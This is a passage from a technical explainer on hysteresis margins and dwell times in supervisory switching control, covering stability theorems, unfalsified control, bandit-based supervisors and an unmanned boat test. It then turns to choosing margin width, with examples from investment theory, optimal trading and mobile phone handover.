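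The strength of the noise affects N0 but not τa. Noise ten times as strong can raise K a hundredfold, because the signals add up squared errors. In the example, this adds 33 switches to the chatter bound. A designer can therefore choose h and λ without knowing the strength of the noise, provided it is bounded.

For stability, this average dwell time has to be long enough for the system. The lemma limits the incumbents' error only after weighting it by exp(λt), so the system must settle faster than the monitoring signals forget. The condition that Vu and colleagues use is

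log(1 + h)/(mλ) > ln μ/(λ0 − λ),

with λ smaller than λ0. A small enough λ always satisfies it, because the left side then grows without limit while the right side approaches ln μ/λ0. Hespanha and Morse proved for linear plants that all the variables then stay bounded, whatever the starting state and however strong the noise and disturbances, as long as these are bounded too. As far as they knew, theirs was the first analysis of a hysteresis rule that did not depend on the switching coming to an end. Vu and colleagues extended it to nonlinear plants for which a designer can find suitable estimators and controllers, which is difficult in general.

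"Bounded" can be a very weak promise, though. Vu and colleagues simulated the plant

dy/dt = y² + p·u + d,

where p was 1 but the supervisor knew only that it was −2, −1, 1 or 2, and d was a random disturbance between −10 and 10. They set h to 0.02 and λ to 0.0002, which gives an average dwell time of 24.8 seconds, comfortably above the required 10.6. The output stayed below 8 in size for the 1.5 seconds that they plotted.

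The theorem guarantees far less. In this example, the disturbance can push the correct model's error as high as 2, the signals accumulate a function that rises with the sixth power of the error, and ε is one millionth. This gives a chatter bound, N0, of about 6,500 switches. The proof's limit on the Lyapunov function contains the factor μ^(1 + N0), which has nearly 30,000 digits when μ is 39,400. The simulation is a better guide to the size of the excursions, but at 1.5 seconds it is too short to test an average dwell time of 25.

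### Using a timer instead

A supervisor needs only a timer to enforce a fixed dwell time. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) describes a learning algorithm that picks controllers at random, with probabilities based on their past performance. The algorithm rarely switches but can still switch twice in quick succession, so a filter holds each controller for at least τ time steps.

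The required τ is easy to calculate if every controller suits the plant. Suppose that after t steps, and apart from disturbances, each controller has reduced the state to at most κ·ρ^t times its initial size, where ρ is below 1 and κ allows for some early overshoot. The state is sure to shrink during each stay if κ·ρ^τ is below 1, which means that

τ > log κ/log(1/ρ).

With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, eleven steps are enough.

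The timer keeps a controller connected even if it does not suit the plant. In the two-model plant, a dwell time of two seconds would keep the wrong controller connected while the output grew 400-fold. The supervisor with a margin of 0.5 replaced it after 0.15 seconds. *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* (2026) reports a milder case. If the system starts in an unsuitable mode with time left on the timer, its Lyapunov function may rise until the timer runs out, and the state can temporarily leave the region where the controller is supposed to keep it. The paper attributes this overshoot to the timer rather than to a loose proof.

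Morse's objection that some nonlinear plants can reach infinity during the dwell time applies however short that time is, because a larger output reaches infinity sooner. The plant that Vu and colleagues simulated, with no disturbance and the controller designed for p = −1, follows dy/dt = y(1 + y)², which takes 0.19 seconds to reach infinity from 1 and about 0.004 seconds from 10. With a margin instead of a dwell time, the supervisor can switch at any moment. The incumbent's prediction error grows with the output, so under the theorem's conditions the supervisor switches before the output reaches infinity.

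*Robust output stabilization* (2009) compares the two kinds of supervisor and finds advantages in both. The hysteresis supervisor can switch as soon as the output reaches a threshold, while with the dwell-time supervisor the output may go well past the threshold during the dwell time. However, the dwell-time supervisor has a tighter guaranteed limit on the output if the designer chooses a suitable dwell time that varies with the size of the output.

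The objection about escape to infinity does not apply to linear plants, because their states cannot become infinite in finite time. Hespanha and colleagues note that Morse's dwell-time supervisors of 1996 and 1997 already handled noise and disturbances in such plants. They add that one of Morse's techniques would remove the restrictions on h and λ in the linear case, so any average dwell time would work.

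In some systems the margin alone guarantees a fixed minimum dwell time. The thermostat with a 1°C band never runs for less than 10 minutes, because the room warms by no more than 6°C an hour. The same holds for any scores that change at a limited speed. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses this fact in its stability conditions for AI agents.

### Hierarchical hysteresis

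The formula log(1 + h)/(mλ) goes to zero as the number of candidate models grows, so with infinitely many models, a margin between individual models would guarantee no limit on the rate of switching. Applying the margin between subsets of models, as described earlier, avoids this problem. Hespanha and colleagues call this rule hierarchical hysteresis.

Suppose a robot arm may carry from 0 to 10 kg. The designer divides this range into five subsets, each 2 kg wide, and prepares one controller for each. The supervisor is using the controller for 2 to 4 kg, with h = 0.5. The best-fitting model in that subset is the one for 3.9 kg, with a signal of 1.2, and the best-fitting model overall is the one for 4.3 kg, with a signal of 1.0. The supervisor keeps its current controller because 1.2 is less than 1.5 times 1.0. It changes to the controller for 4 to 6 kg only if the lowest signal in its own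 subset rises to 1.5 while the best signal outside stays at 1.0. If the best estimate of the load drifts from 2.5 to 3.5 kg, the supervisor doesn't switch, because both loads are in the same subset.

With five subsets and λ = 0.02, the average dwell time is 4.1 seconds. Smaller subsets would let each controller fit its models more closely but would also allow more switching.

Hespanha and colleagues proved that all the variables stay bounded under any bounded noise and disturbances if the supervisor uses this rule, the average dwell time is long enough, and the plant is linear and matches one of the models. If the noise and disturbances die away, the output ends up within a distance of zero that the designer can make as small as desired by reducing ε. Reducing ε also raises the chatter bound, by 28 switches for each tenfold reduction when there are five subsets and h = 0.5. The proof doesn't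 hold if ε is set to zero, but the supervisor can lower ε in steps as it runs, and the output can then converge to zero.

The guarantee is weaker if the plant has unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour that all the models leave out, such as a slight vibration in the arm. A large input can then make even the best model's error large. That model's monitoring signal is no longer known in advance to be bounded, so the average dwell time does not follow from the lemma. The proof instead shows that if the unmodelled part is small enough, the controller cannot keep amplifying the error it causes. For any limits on the noise, the disturbances and the starting state, there is some positive amount of unmodelled dynamics below which everything stays bounded. The theorem gives no figure for that amount, which may be smaller for a plant that starts further from rest.

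## What happens when the system changes or no candidate controller fits?

A plant can change while the supervisor is running, as when a robot arm picks up a heavier load and the controller that suited it begins to fail. A supervisor that has been adding up errors for a long time responds slowly, because the new evidence has to outweigh all the earlier evidence. Discarding old evidence lets it respond faster, but the accumulated evidence is also what makes the switching stop.

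### How a long record delays a switch

Suppose that two candidates have both accumulated error at a rate c for a time T, so each monitoring signal stands at cT. The plant then changes. The incumbent's error rate jumps to c′, while the challenger's stays at c. With a proportional margin, the supervisor switches after a further s seconds, when

cT + c′s = (1 + h)(cT + cs).

Solving for s gives the delay:

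s = hcT/(c′ − (1 + h)c).

With c = 1, c′ = 3 and h = 0.5, the delay is about 333 seconds after a record of 1,000 seconds, and about 3,333 seconds after a record of 10,000 seconds. The incumbent performs three times as badly as the challenger throughout the delay.

The formula holds only if the denominator is positive. If c′ is 1.4, the ratio of the two signals approaches 1.4 but never reaches 1.5, so the supervisor never switches. According to Alhajri and Safonov, a positive margin inherently tends to slow a supervisor's response. In this example, reducing h from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the shorter delay from 333 seconds to 53.

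With an additive margin, the delay is h/(c′ − c), which does not depend on T. A margin of 50 would give a delay of 25 seconds after either record. However, random noise makes the difference between two running totals wander, typically by an amount that grows with the square root of time. The difference between two equally good candidates will therefore eventually exceed any fixed margin by chance.

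If the change makes the incumbent unstable, the supervisor switches quickly even with a long record, but the error can grow a lot before it does. Suppose the incumbent's error starts at 1 and grows twentyfold every second, as with the wrong controller in the two-model plant. With h = 0.5 and a record 1,000 seconds long, the supervisor switches after 1.3 seconds, when the error has reached 55. With a record 10,000 seconds long, it switches after 1.7 seconds, when the error has reached 173.

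### Forgetting old errors

A forgetting factor removes the dependence on T. With the weights exp(−λt) described earlier, both signals level off at c/λ. After the change, the incumbent's signal climbs towards c′/λ, and the supervisor switches after

(1/λ)·ln[(c′ − c)/(c′ − (1 + h)c)].

With the same error rates and λ = 0.02 per second, the delay is 14 seconds, however long the plant has been running. The guaranteed average dwell time for two candidates is about 10 seconds. Both figures are proportional to 1/λ, so halving the delay also doubles the rate at which noise may cause switches.

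A finite memory has a similar effect. If the supervisor counts only the errors from the last W seconds, the delay is hcW/(c′ − c), or 25 seconds for a 100-second window. But a large error keeps its full weight until it is W seconds old and then drops out all at once, so the supervisor may switch without any new evidence. The rescaling that extended the finite-switching lemma to forgetful signals also fails, because a signal can fall arbitrarily fast when a large error leaves the window.

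Both methods can discard evidence that still applies. Wrong models accumulate hardly any new error under a good controller, so once the old errors that ruled them out fade, a little noise may be enough to reconnect a bad controller.

### Ranking controllers without a correct model

A supervisor that relies on prediction error also needs one of its models to be nearly right. Michael Safonov and his co-workers developed an alternative called unfalsified control, which ranks the controllers themselves using the plant's recorded inputs and outputs. A controller is "falsified" when the record shows that it would have missed a required level of performance.

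The supervisor has to evaluate controllers that were not running when it recorded the data. For each one, it calculates a fictitious reference, the target that would have led this controller to produce the recorded inputs and outputs. It then compares the size of the recorded signals with the size of that target. Large signals in response to a small target count against the controller.

The plant is again dy/dt = y + b·u, with b = −1 and an initial output of 1. The candidates are now u = 2(r − y) and u = −2(r − y), where r is the value the output should follow. The actual target is zero, so the first candidate is the controller u = −2y, which is wrong for this plant. While it runs, the output grows. The second candidate would have produced the same input only if r had been 2y. Its target would then have been growing too, and the output would have grown no faster than the target. The record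 therefore contains no evidence that the second controller is unstable, but it does show the output growing under the first controller with a target of zero.

A typical score, which this literature calls a cost, is the highest value so far of

∫[(r − y)² + u²] ds / (∫r² ds + a constant),

where r is the controller's fictitious reference. With a constant of 1, the first controller's cost grows without limit while it runs, and the second's stays below 1.25. With an additive margin of 0.5, the supervisor switches after 0.14 seconds, when the output has reached 1.5. It needs no model of the plant and never uses the value of b.

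Such a score is useful only if it reveals instability. Wang, Paul and colleagues, in *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, call this requirement cost detectability. Suppose the switching has stopped. The final controller's cost must then stay bounded if the record is consistent with stability, and grow without limit if it is not. This must hold for every possible plant. (Stability here means that the size of the signals stays within a fixed multiple of the size of the target, plus a constant.)

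The score above has this property if the supervisor can use a stable calculation to recover each controller's fictitious reference from the record. If the calculation is unstable, the fictitious reference can grow as fast as the output of a failing plant, which keeps their ratio small. Accumulated prediction error can also lack this property. Alhajri and Safonov give an example that requires prior assumptions about the plant, and they leave open whether any cost-detectable score would allow a margin of zero.

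Wang and colleagues combined cost detectability with the convergence result of Morse, Mayne and Goodwin. The cost never falls, so if at least one candidate stabilises the plant, the switching stops. The final controller's cost is then bounded, and cost detectability implies that the system is stable. The result holds even if the plant is nonlinear or arbitrarily complex. Cheong observes in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control With Weak Cost-detectability* that the proof needs only half of the cost-detectability condition, that a bounded final cost implies stability. This permits a wider choice of cost functions.

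The guarantee doesn't rule out poor behaviour before the last switch. In the example, the supervisor reconnects the wrong controller soon after removing it. The right controller now has a target of zero and an output that is still decaying from 1.5, so its cost rises. The supervisor switches nine times, and the output peaks at 1.5, 2.2, 3.9, 9 and 27 before the right controller stays connected. The right controller's cost can never exceed 5, but with a margin of 0.5 the supervisor keeps reconnecting the wrong controller until the wrong controller's cost is close to 5. With a margin of 5, the supervisor switches once and the output peaks at 2.9.

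Jin, Chang and Safonov, in *A Fading Memory Data-Driven Algorithm for Controller Switching*, describe the same weakness. A small margin lets the algorithm try every controller too many times, and each time it returns to a destabilising one, the signals reach a higher level than before.

### Unfalsified control of a changing plant

The highest cost a controller has reached so far never decreases. If the plant changes repeatedly, a controller that once performed badly keeps that high cost, even if it is now the only suitable one. The current controller's cost must rise above that level before the supervisor replaces it, which raises the level for the next change.

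Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues (2013), in *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants*, simulated a robot arm whose moment of inertia alternated between 0.0001 and 0.02 every 500 seconds. Each of two controllers stabilised the arm at only one of these values. When the supervisor kept a permanent record of the controllers' costs, the disturbance after each change was larger than the one before. Their alternative was to reset all the costs to zero from time to time, which kept them bounded and let the supervisor keep changing controllers.

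Resetting a supervisor's costs at the wrong moment can be dangerous. If a bad controller has left the plant with large signals, the reset erases the evidence of how they arose. Repeated resets like this can let the signals grow without limit, even though each interval between resets looks acceptable. The supervisor therefore has to use the recorded data to decide when a reset is safe.

The first version of the rule waits for a quiet period before resetting the costs. In *Unfalsified Adaptive Switching Supervisory Control of Time Varying Systems* (Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues, 2009), the supervisor starts a clock whenever the controller changes or the largest fictitious reference rises by more than a set amount. It resets the costs once ρⁿ·A falls below a chosen limit, where n is the number of steps since the clock started, A is the size of that reference, and ρ is slightly less than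 1. With ρ = 0.99, A = 100 and a limit of 1, it waits 459 steps.

The paper proves stability for plants with large, sudden changes, provided that enough time passes between them. The proof limits the number of switches in much the same way as the earlier bound for an additive margin. With N candidates and a lowest cost that never exceeds J, the limit is N times J/h, with J/h rounded up. In the example with two controllers, J = 5 and h = 0.5, the limit is 20 switches. The minimum time between plant changes also contains the factor J/h, because each possible switch can postpone the reset.

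*Dealing with plant variations in multi-model unfalsified switching control* (Battistelli, Mosca and Tesi, 2011) brings models back into the score. Each candidate has a reference loop, which is its controller connected to its own model. The score is the percentage discrepancy between the recorded data and what this loop would have done with the fictitious reference. The supervisor may reset the scores only when the real system's behaviour is also almost that close to what the incumbent's reference loop would do with the actual target. The stability guarantee doesn't require the models to be correct, but it again requires a stabilising candidate at every moment and the system to change infrequently. According to the paper, a dense enough set of models can greatly reduce the disturbance while the supervisor searches.

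The 2013 rule needs no models. It calculates the ratio of the recorded signals to the actual target and their ratio to the incumbent's fictitious reference. It allows a reset only if the first ratio is not much larger than the second. The incumbent's cost limits the second ratio, so signals that pass this test are also reasonable for the actual target.

Battistelli and colleagues proved that the system remains stable under this rule if the plant changes in either of two ways:

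- It may jump, if each interval between jumps is long enough for the effects of the last one to fade and for two resets to follow.
- It may drift, if it does so slowly enough. The ranges of plants that the controllers can handle must overlap, so that the plant enters a new range before it leaves the old one.

Both results assume that the plant is linear at each moment, that some candidate would stabilise it if it stopped changing, and that the target and disturbances are bounded. Larger disturbances require longer intervals between jumps, so an engineer who does not know how large the disturbances can get cannot calculate the necessary interval in advance.

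Resets can also help when the plant stays the same. In another simulation, two controllers stabilised the plant, but only one performed well. A burst of noise led the supervisor to replace the better one. The supervisor never switched back when it used a permanent record, but with resets it did so promptly after the next one.

The drawback of resetting the record is that the supervisor may never stop switching, even if the plant is constant. Battistelli and colleagues suggest keeping a minimum length of record at each reset. A longer minimum reduces false alarms but makes the supervisor slower to discard outdated evidence.

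Jin and colleagues instead used a forgetting factor in the cost and replaced the margin with a threshold. The supervisor keeps its controller until the cost exceeds the threshold, then removes that controller from the list of available candidates, connects the remaining one with the lowest cost and raises the threshold. In their simulation, the effect of the plant's input reversed at step 200. The output then peaked lower than it did with a permanent record and a margin, but the supervisor switched two more times. The two runs also differed in the switching rule and in a constant in the cost, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of forgetting. The threshold never falls, which helps the search end, but after many plant changes the cost must rise higher before the supervisor switches.

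### When every candidate is bad

All these guarantees require at least one candidate that can stabilise the plant. Suppose b in the example is −0.3. The controller u = −2y then gives dy/dt = 1.6y, and u = 2y gives dy/dt = 0.4y, so the output grows with either one. Whichever controller is running, its cost eventually exceeds the other's by the margin, so the supervisor switches back and forth forever and the output grows without limit.

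The threshold method does no better when no candidate works. Once Jin and colleagues' supervisor has falsified every candidate, it restores them all and raises the threshold. This is sensible if one was falsified unfairly, perhaps because the previous controller had left the signals large, but if none works, the signals can grow larger each round.

A supervisor that uses prediction error can fail without switching. If no model fits, two monitoring signals may grow at nearly the same rate. Their ratio then stays below 1 + h, so the supervisor keeps the same controller while the plant's state diverges.

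A margin applies only to comparisons between candidates, so it cannot show that all of them are inadequate. Detecting that requires an absolute limit, for instance on the output, and the system also needs a safe response when the plant exceeds that limit, such as shutting down. Some plants, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe resting state and cannot simply switch off their controllers.

### An experiment with an unmanned boat

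In *Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle*, Bertaska and von Ellenrieder (2017) tested a proportional margin on a 4.9-metre catamaran with two pivoting propellers. The boat's task changed rather than the boat itself. One controller was for travelling between locations, one for holding a position and heading, and one for reversing.

The supervisor repeatedly simulated the boat's motion a short time ahead under each controller and added up the predicted squared errors in position and heading. It combined each controller's total with its earlier ones, weighted by a forgetting factor, and applied the margin to the resulting scores.

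The boat held its position facing east for 30 seconds, travelled 80 metres east at up to 1 metre per second, held its new position facing west for 30 seconds, returned to the start and held its position there for 30 seconds. After about 70 metres of the outward leg, the supervisor selected the reversing controller to brake. While the boat was holding position, the supervisor used a mixture of controllers, for example to reverse when the boat had drifted too far forward.

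The authors ran the course four times with the supervisor and up to four times with each controller alone. These are the average squared errors, integrated over the course:

| Controller | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with all three | 1,142 | 98,663 |
| Travelling only | 1,255 | 951,679 |
| Position-holding only | 5,900 | 242,036 |
| Reversing only | 51,207 | 6,210,014 |

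The supervisor's position error was only 9 per cent lower than the travelling controller's, but its heading error was about 90 per cent lower. The travelling controller follows a path well but cannot hold a required heading.

The experiment supports switching between specialised controllers, but it provides little evidence about the margin. Bertaska and von Ellenrieder did not report the value of h or run the supervisor without hysteresis. They also did not report how much the runs varied. The wind, current and waves on the sheltered lake were mild.

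### Learning which controller matches

A supervisor can also guard against outdated or misleading evidence by testing candidates it has rarely used. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) does this with a bandit algorithm, which balances trying different options against using the best one so far.

The supervisor runs one controller at a time for an episode of fixed length, then applies two tests to the recorded outputs. The first checks whether the outputs have moved too far from what the controller's own model predicts, which suggests instability. The second adds small random inputs to the plant and checks whether it responds as the model predicts. Each test first estimates the plant's state at the start of the episode and subtracts its effect, so that the previous controller's effects don't count against the current one.

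A controller scores 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise. To choose a controller for the next episode, the supervisor adds a bonus to each controller's average score and picks the one with the highest total. A controller's bonus shrinks as it is used for more episodes. After a set number of episodes, the supervisor commits to the controller it has used most.

With high probability, this is the controller that matches the plant, and the search takes O(N log² N) steps for N candidates. Going from 20 to 200 candidates multiplies this bound by about 31, compared with 100 for the O(N²) bound of the authors' previous method.

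The result requires the plant to be linear and to match one of the models exactly. It also has three more technical assumptions:

- With the matching controller, the outputs over a known number of steps reveal the plant's internal state.
- Every unstable combination of plant and controller grows by at least a fixed percentage per step.
- For any given controller, the possible plants respond to the random inputs in measurably different ways. Halving the smallest difference roughly quadruples the episode length that the second test needs.

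The plant must also stay the same. If the plant changes after the supervisor has settled on a controller, the algorithm does not restart the search.

Signals can grow large during the search. The first test has at least a 2/5 chance of detecting a destabilising controller in each episode, so the chance of missing one five times in a row is up to 8 per cent. The proven upper bound on the signals grows exponentially with N log N. Sun and Jadbabaie consider this worst case very unlikely, because it requires all the destabilising controllers to run consecutively.

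One simulation used an unstable plant with an unknown gain between 1 and 40, and 21 models with gains spaced 20 per cent apart. The true gain was the highest of the 21, the search began at the lowest, and the plant started far from rest. The bandit supervisor produced a smaller initial disturbance than a conventional supervisor based on prediction error, but it went on testing other candidates in three separate periods after the conventional one had settled.

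The conventional supervisor used a dwell time of 0.2 seconds and a forgetting factor of 0.04, and had no hysteresis margin. The bandit supervisor's episodes also lasted up to 0.2 seconds, but it could end one early if the outputs crossed the instability threshold. Sun and Jadbabaie attribute the smaller disturbance mainly to this early stopping. They tuned both supervisors for this one scenario. They did not test a supervisor with a margin, which could also have replaced a failing controller before 0.2 seconds had passed.

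## How wide should the margin be?

A narrow margin lets noise trigger useless switches, but widening it delays useful ones. In simple cases, a designer can calculate the size of both errors. If the loss from each switch is known, there is also a formula for the width that balances the two.

### False switches and late switches

Suppose two options are equally good, and each has a score that estimates its value per minute, with high scores being good. Every reading contains an independent random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of s√2, so the chance that the challenger appears better by at least h is

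1 − Φ(h/(s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

A late switch happens when the challenger really has become better. If its advantage starts at zero and grows at a steady rate r, a system with perfect readings switches after h/r minutes. The advantage averages h/2 during that time, so the delay costs

(h/2)·(h/r) = h²/(2r).

With s = 0.1 and an advantage that grows by 0.01 each minute, the two errors are as follows:

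| Margin h | Chance of a false switch per comparison | Delay | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none | 0 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 10 minutes | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 20 minutes | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 30 minutes | 4.5 |

Each further 0.1 prevents fewer false switches than the last and adds more to the loss.

The percentages apply to a single comparison between two options. With new, independent errors every minute, a 1.7 per cent chance means about one false switch an hour. With ten equally good challengers, the chance that at least one clears a margin of 0.3 rises to about 10 per cent. A system that compares often or has many options therefore needs a wider margin or more accurate readings.

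Averaging four independent readings halves the error, so a margin of 0.15 gives the same 1.7 per cent as a margin of 0.3 did with single readings. The delay falls from 30 minutes to about 16.5, including 1.5 minutes because the average of four readings taken a minute apart lags behind the latest one. Averaging helps less if the errors persist from one reading to the next.

The loss formula has r in the denominator, so the loss is larger when a challenger pulls ahead slowly. With h = 0.2 and an advantage that grows by 0.001 a minute, the delay is 200 minutes and the loss is 20, ten times the figure in the table.

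### Momentary and accumulated scores

If the alternative's advantage stops growing before it reaches h, a system with perfect readings never switches. For example, with h = 0.2, a system stays at a constant disadvantage of 0.15 a minute and loses 216 a day. This is called lock-in, where a system stays with the incumbent after a switch would have been worthwhile.

Noise can break the lock-in. With s = 0.1, the better challenger clears the margin in 36 per cent of comparisons, so the system soon switches. It is then unlikely to switch back, because the worse option clears the margin in only 0.7 per cent of comparisons.

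It is more dependable to add up the challenger's advantage over time and switch when the total reaches a limit H. With H = 2, the constant advantage of 0.15 triggers a switch after 13 minutes. An advantage that grows by 0.01 a minute triggers one after 20 minutes, the same as with a momentary margin of 0.2. But when the advantage grows by 0.001 a minute, the switch comes after 63 minutes, compared with 200 for the momentary margin. The loss before the switch is 2 in all three cases.

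If the challenger stays ahead, setting H equal to the loss from a switch, k, guarantees at most twice the loss of the best choice in hindsight. If the total loss from waiting never reaches k, the system never switches, which is the best choice. If it does reach k, the system loses k by waiting and another k by switching, whereas switching immediately would have lost only k.

As in adaptive control, random errors eventually push an accumulated score past any fixed limit, and a long record in the incumbent's favour delays a switch. If the system forgets old errors, lock-in returns, because a constant disadvantage d then accumulates only to d/λ, where λ is the forgetting rate. With a margin of H = 2 and λ = 0.1 per minute, the system never switches in response to a constant disadvantage below 0.2.

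### When waiting is the best policy

The margin discussed so far protects the system against errors in its scores. A margin can also be the best policy for someone who knows the current values exactly, if each switch carries a penalty and the values may change again.

In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), the economist Avinash Dixit used this idea to explain why firms seem slow to act. He observed that they wait to invest until the price of their product is substantially above its long-run average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. Both habits appear to contradict the standard theory of investment.

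Suppose a firm can build a factory for £100 million, either today or in a year. By then it will know whether the factory is worth £160 million or £60 million, which are equally likely. Building today gives an expected gain of £10 million, plus the first year's profit. Waiting, and building only if the factory is worth £160 million, gives an expected gain of £30 million. The firm should therefore wait unless the first year's profit exceeds £20 million, even though building today is profitable on average.

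The opportunity to invest resembles a financial option, which its holder gives up by using it. Closing a factory also gives up an option, because the firm would have to pay again to reopen it. A firm can therefore be sensible to run at a loss for a while in case the price recovers.

The firm therefore keeps doing what it did before across a range of prices. A temporary price rise can bring a firm into a market, and the firm may stay after the price falls back. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) defines hysteresis in economics as these "permanent effects of temporary shifts".

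A range of inaction is optimal only for certain kinds of cost. Bertola (2009), in *Options, Inaction, and Uncertainty*, explains that if the cost of acting rises smoothly from zero with the size of the action, the best policy is to adjust continuously. If even the smallest action has a distinct cost, the best policy is to do nothing for a while and then make a larger change. Switching between controllers or plans usually has the second kind of cost, because a system cannot switch partway.

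### The cube-root rule

In the simplest case, the best margin has an exact formula. Suppose an online service can run at either of two server sites. Let x be the amount by which the other site is currently cheaper, in dollars per hour. Suppose x follows Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over t hours has mean zero and variance σ²t. Each move costs k dollars, and the service does not discount future costs. The service moves when x reaches b and moves back when the original site becomes cheaper by b. The half-width b is the margin h.

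We can find the best value of b with an argument from *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012), which considers a trader who can hold either of two opposite positions. Suppose x is at b − u, a tiny amount u short of the threshold. The service can move now or wait until x reaches either b or −b.

If x reaches b first, the service would have moved anyway, so moving early adds nothing to its moving costs. If x reaches −b first, the service has to move back, and it has paid 2k that it could have avoided by waiting. For a random walk with no trend, the chance of reaching −b first is the distance to b divided by the width of the whole band, or u/(2b). The expected extra cost of moving now is therefore

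2k·u/(2b) = k·u/b.

In return, the service saves x dollars an hour until x reaches one of the edges. Call the expected total saving S(x). As time passes, the service collects savings at the rate x, while the random movement changes the expected future saving at an average rate of (σ²/2)·S″(x). These must cancel out, since S already includes everything that the service expects to save:

(σ²/2)·S″(x) = −x.

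At either edge there is nothing left to collect, so S(b) and S(−b) are both zero. The solution is

S(x) = x(b² − x²)/(3σ²).

For a very small u, the saving at b − u is 2b²u/(3σ²). If this were more than the expected extra cost, the service should move earlier, and if it were less, it should wait longer. At the best threshold, the two are equal:

2b²u/(3σ²) = k·u/b.

Cancelling u and solving for b gives

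b = (3kσ²/2)^(1/3).

De Lataillade and colleagues obtained the same rule for their trader, who has a signal that predicts the next price change and a position limit. The best strategy is to always hold the largest allowed position, betting on either a rise or a fall, and to reverse it only when the signal passes a threshold. If trading one share costs Γ and the signal typically changes by β in each time step, the threshold is (3Γβ²/2)^(1/3). For each share of the limit, reversing the position costs 2Γ and changes the expected gain per step by twice the signal. Substituting these doubled quantities for k and x in the server formula gives exactly this threshold.

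They also tested their theory by simulation. They tried many thresholds on a long random signal, then repeated the search around the most profitable one. The results closely matched their general formula, which includes the cube root as a special case. The match was worse when the signal's steps were not small compared with the threshold, because the formula treats the movement as continuous.

*Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) traces the cube root to a 1994 paper. De Lataillade and colleagues show that the cube root also applies, when costs are small, to a trader who can hold a position of any size and pays a penalty for risk. That trader leaves the position alone while it is within a band around the ideal one, and the same formula gives half the band's width.

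If the price difference between the server sites typically changes by $1 in an hour, so that σ = 1, the best thresholds are:

| Cost of a move | Move when the other site is cheaper by |
|---|---|
| $0.018 | $0.30 an hour |
| $2.25 | $1.50 an hour |
| $18 | $3 an hour |
| $144 | $6 an hour |

If the loss from each switch is eight times as large, the threshold only doubles, because the loss from waiting rises with the cube of the band's width. A random walk takes about four times as long to cross a band that is twice as wide, and the average loss per hour doubles, so the total loss from waiting also grows eightfold.

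For the same reason, even a tiny cost justifies a noticeable margin. Cutting the cost of a move from $18 to 1.8 cents, a factor of a thousand, lowers the threshold only tenfold, to 30 cents an hour. An advantage of that size would repay the move in under four minutes, but the service should not move for less. Near a tie, waiting costs almost nothing, and a random walk that has just crossed zero will probably cross it again very soon. Brownian motion crosses zero infinitely often in any period immediately after its first crossing, however short, so without a margin even the smallest cost per move would add up without limit. Dixit likewise concluded from his approximations that hysteresis matters even when a decision is only slightly costly to reverse.

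In this formula, σ measures real changes in the options' values, whereas the earlier s measured errors in the scores. Doubling σ widens the band by 59 per cent, even if the service knows both prices perfectly. Measurement errors are another reason for caution.

### When the assumptions change

Advantages often fade. If the price difference tends to return to zero at a rate of ε per hour, an advantage of x is worth x/ε in total to a service that moves once and then stays. The move therefore breaks even when x reaches kε, though this may not be the best margin to require. With k = $18 and ε = 0.01, the break-even advantage is 18 cents an hour.

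This rule ignores later moves. In de Lataillade and colleagues' analysis, the best threshold in this example is still about $3, roughly 17 times higher, because the prices fluctuate enough to reverse the advantage many times. The simpler rule is right when the fluctuations are so small that an advantage seldom covers the cost. Profitable moves are then rare, so the service should make every one.

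At the opposite extreme, each hour's price difference is independent of the last and averages zero. The site that is cheaper now is then no more likely than the other to be cheaper in an hour, so the service should move only if it can recover the full $18 within the hour. The best margin therefore depends heavily on how long an advantage is likely to last.

Switching costs may also differ by direction. In the server example without discounting, only their sum matters, because moves alternate between the two sites. Costs of $30 one way and $6 the other give the same threshold as $18 each way, which is $3 in both directions.

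Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, studied a more general case in which the choice of mode also affects how the system develops. Their example is a company that advertises at either low or high intensity. High intensity costs more but raises the level towards which public goodwill drifts, and revenue rises with goodwill. Each change of intensity has a fixed cost, and the company discounts future profits.

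One of two kinds of policy is provably best for the company. The first is to settle permanently on one intensity, perhaps after a single change at the start. The second is to use two thresholds, switching to high intensity when goodwill rises to the upper one and to low intensity when it falls to the lower one. One of the thresholds may be infinite, in which case the company never switches in that direction. Which policy is best depends on the difference in profit between using high intensity forever and using low intensity forever.

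Greater uncertainty does not always justify a wider margin. Bertola gives an example of a project that costs 3 and would initially earn 0.1 a year, with earnings that grow by 2 per cent a year whether or not the firm has started the project. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the project would be profitable if started today, because earnings already exceed the break-even level of 0.09. Even without uncertainty, the firm does best to wait 20 years, until earnings reach 0.15, because until then it earns more in interest on the 3 it has not spent.

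Now suppose a rival may take the project at any time, at an average rate of 5 per cent a year. Bertola's formula lowers the threshold to 0.1125, which earnings reach after six years. This kind of uncertainty makes waiting riskier, so the firm should act sooner. A system should likewise require a smaller margin before switching to a good challenger that may soon disappear.

### Evidence from mobile phone handover

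Mobile networks involve the same trade-off when a phone moves between cells, the areas served by different antennas. If the phone switches too readily, it may return to the old cell almost immediately, which engineers call a ping-pong. Each switch adds signalling traffic, and in the most common type of switch, the phone disconnects from the old cell before connecting to the new one. If the phone switches too late, the signal may become so weak that the link fails.

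The usual rule in 4G and 5G networks is called Event A3. *Enabling AI-Native Mobility in 6G* (2026), which presents measurements from a real network, writes its entry condition as

neighbour's signal > current signal + offset + hysteresis.

The phone then starts a timer, the time-to-trigger. It asks for a handover when the timer runs out, unless the exit condition has been met before then:

neighbour's signal < current signal + offset − hysteresis.

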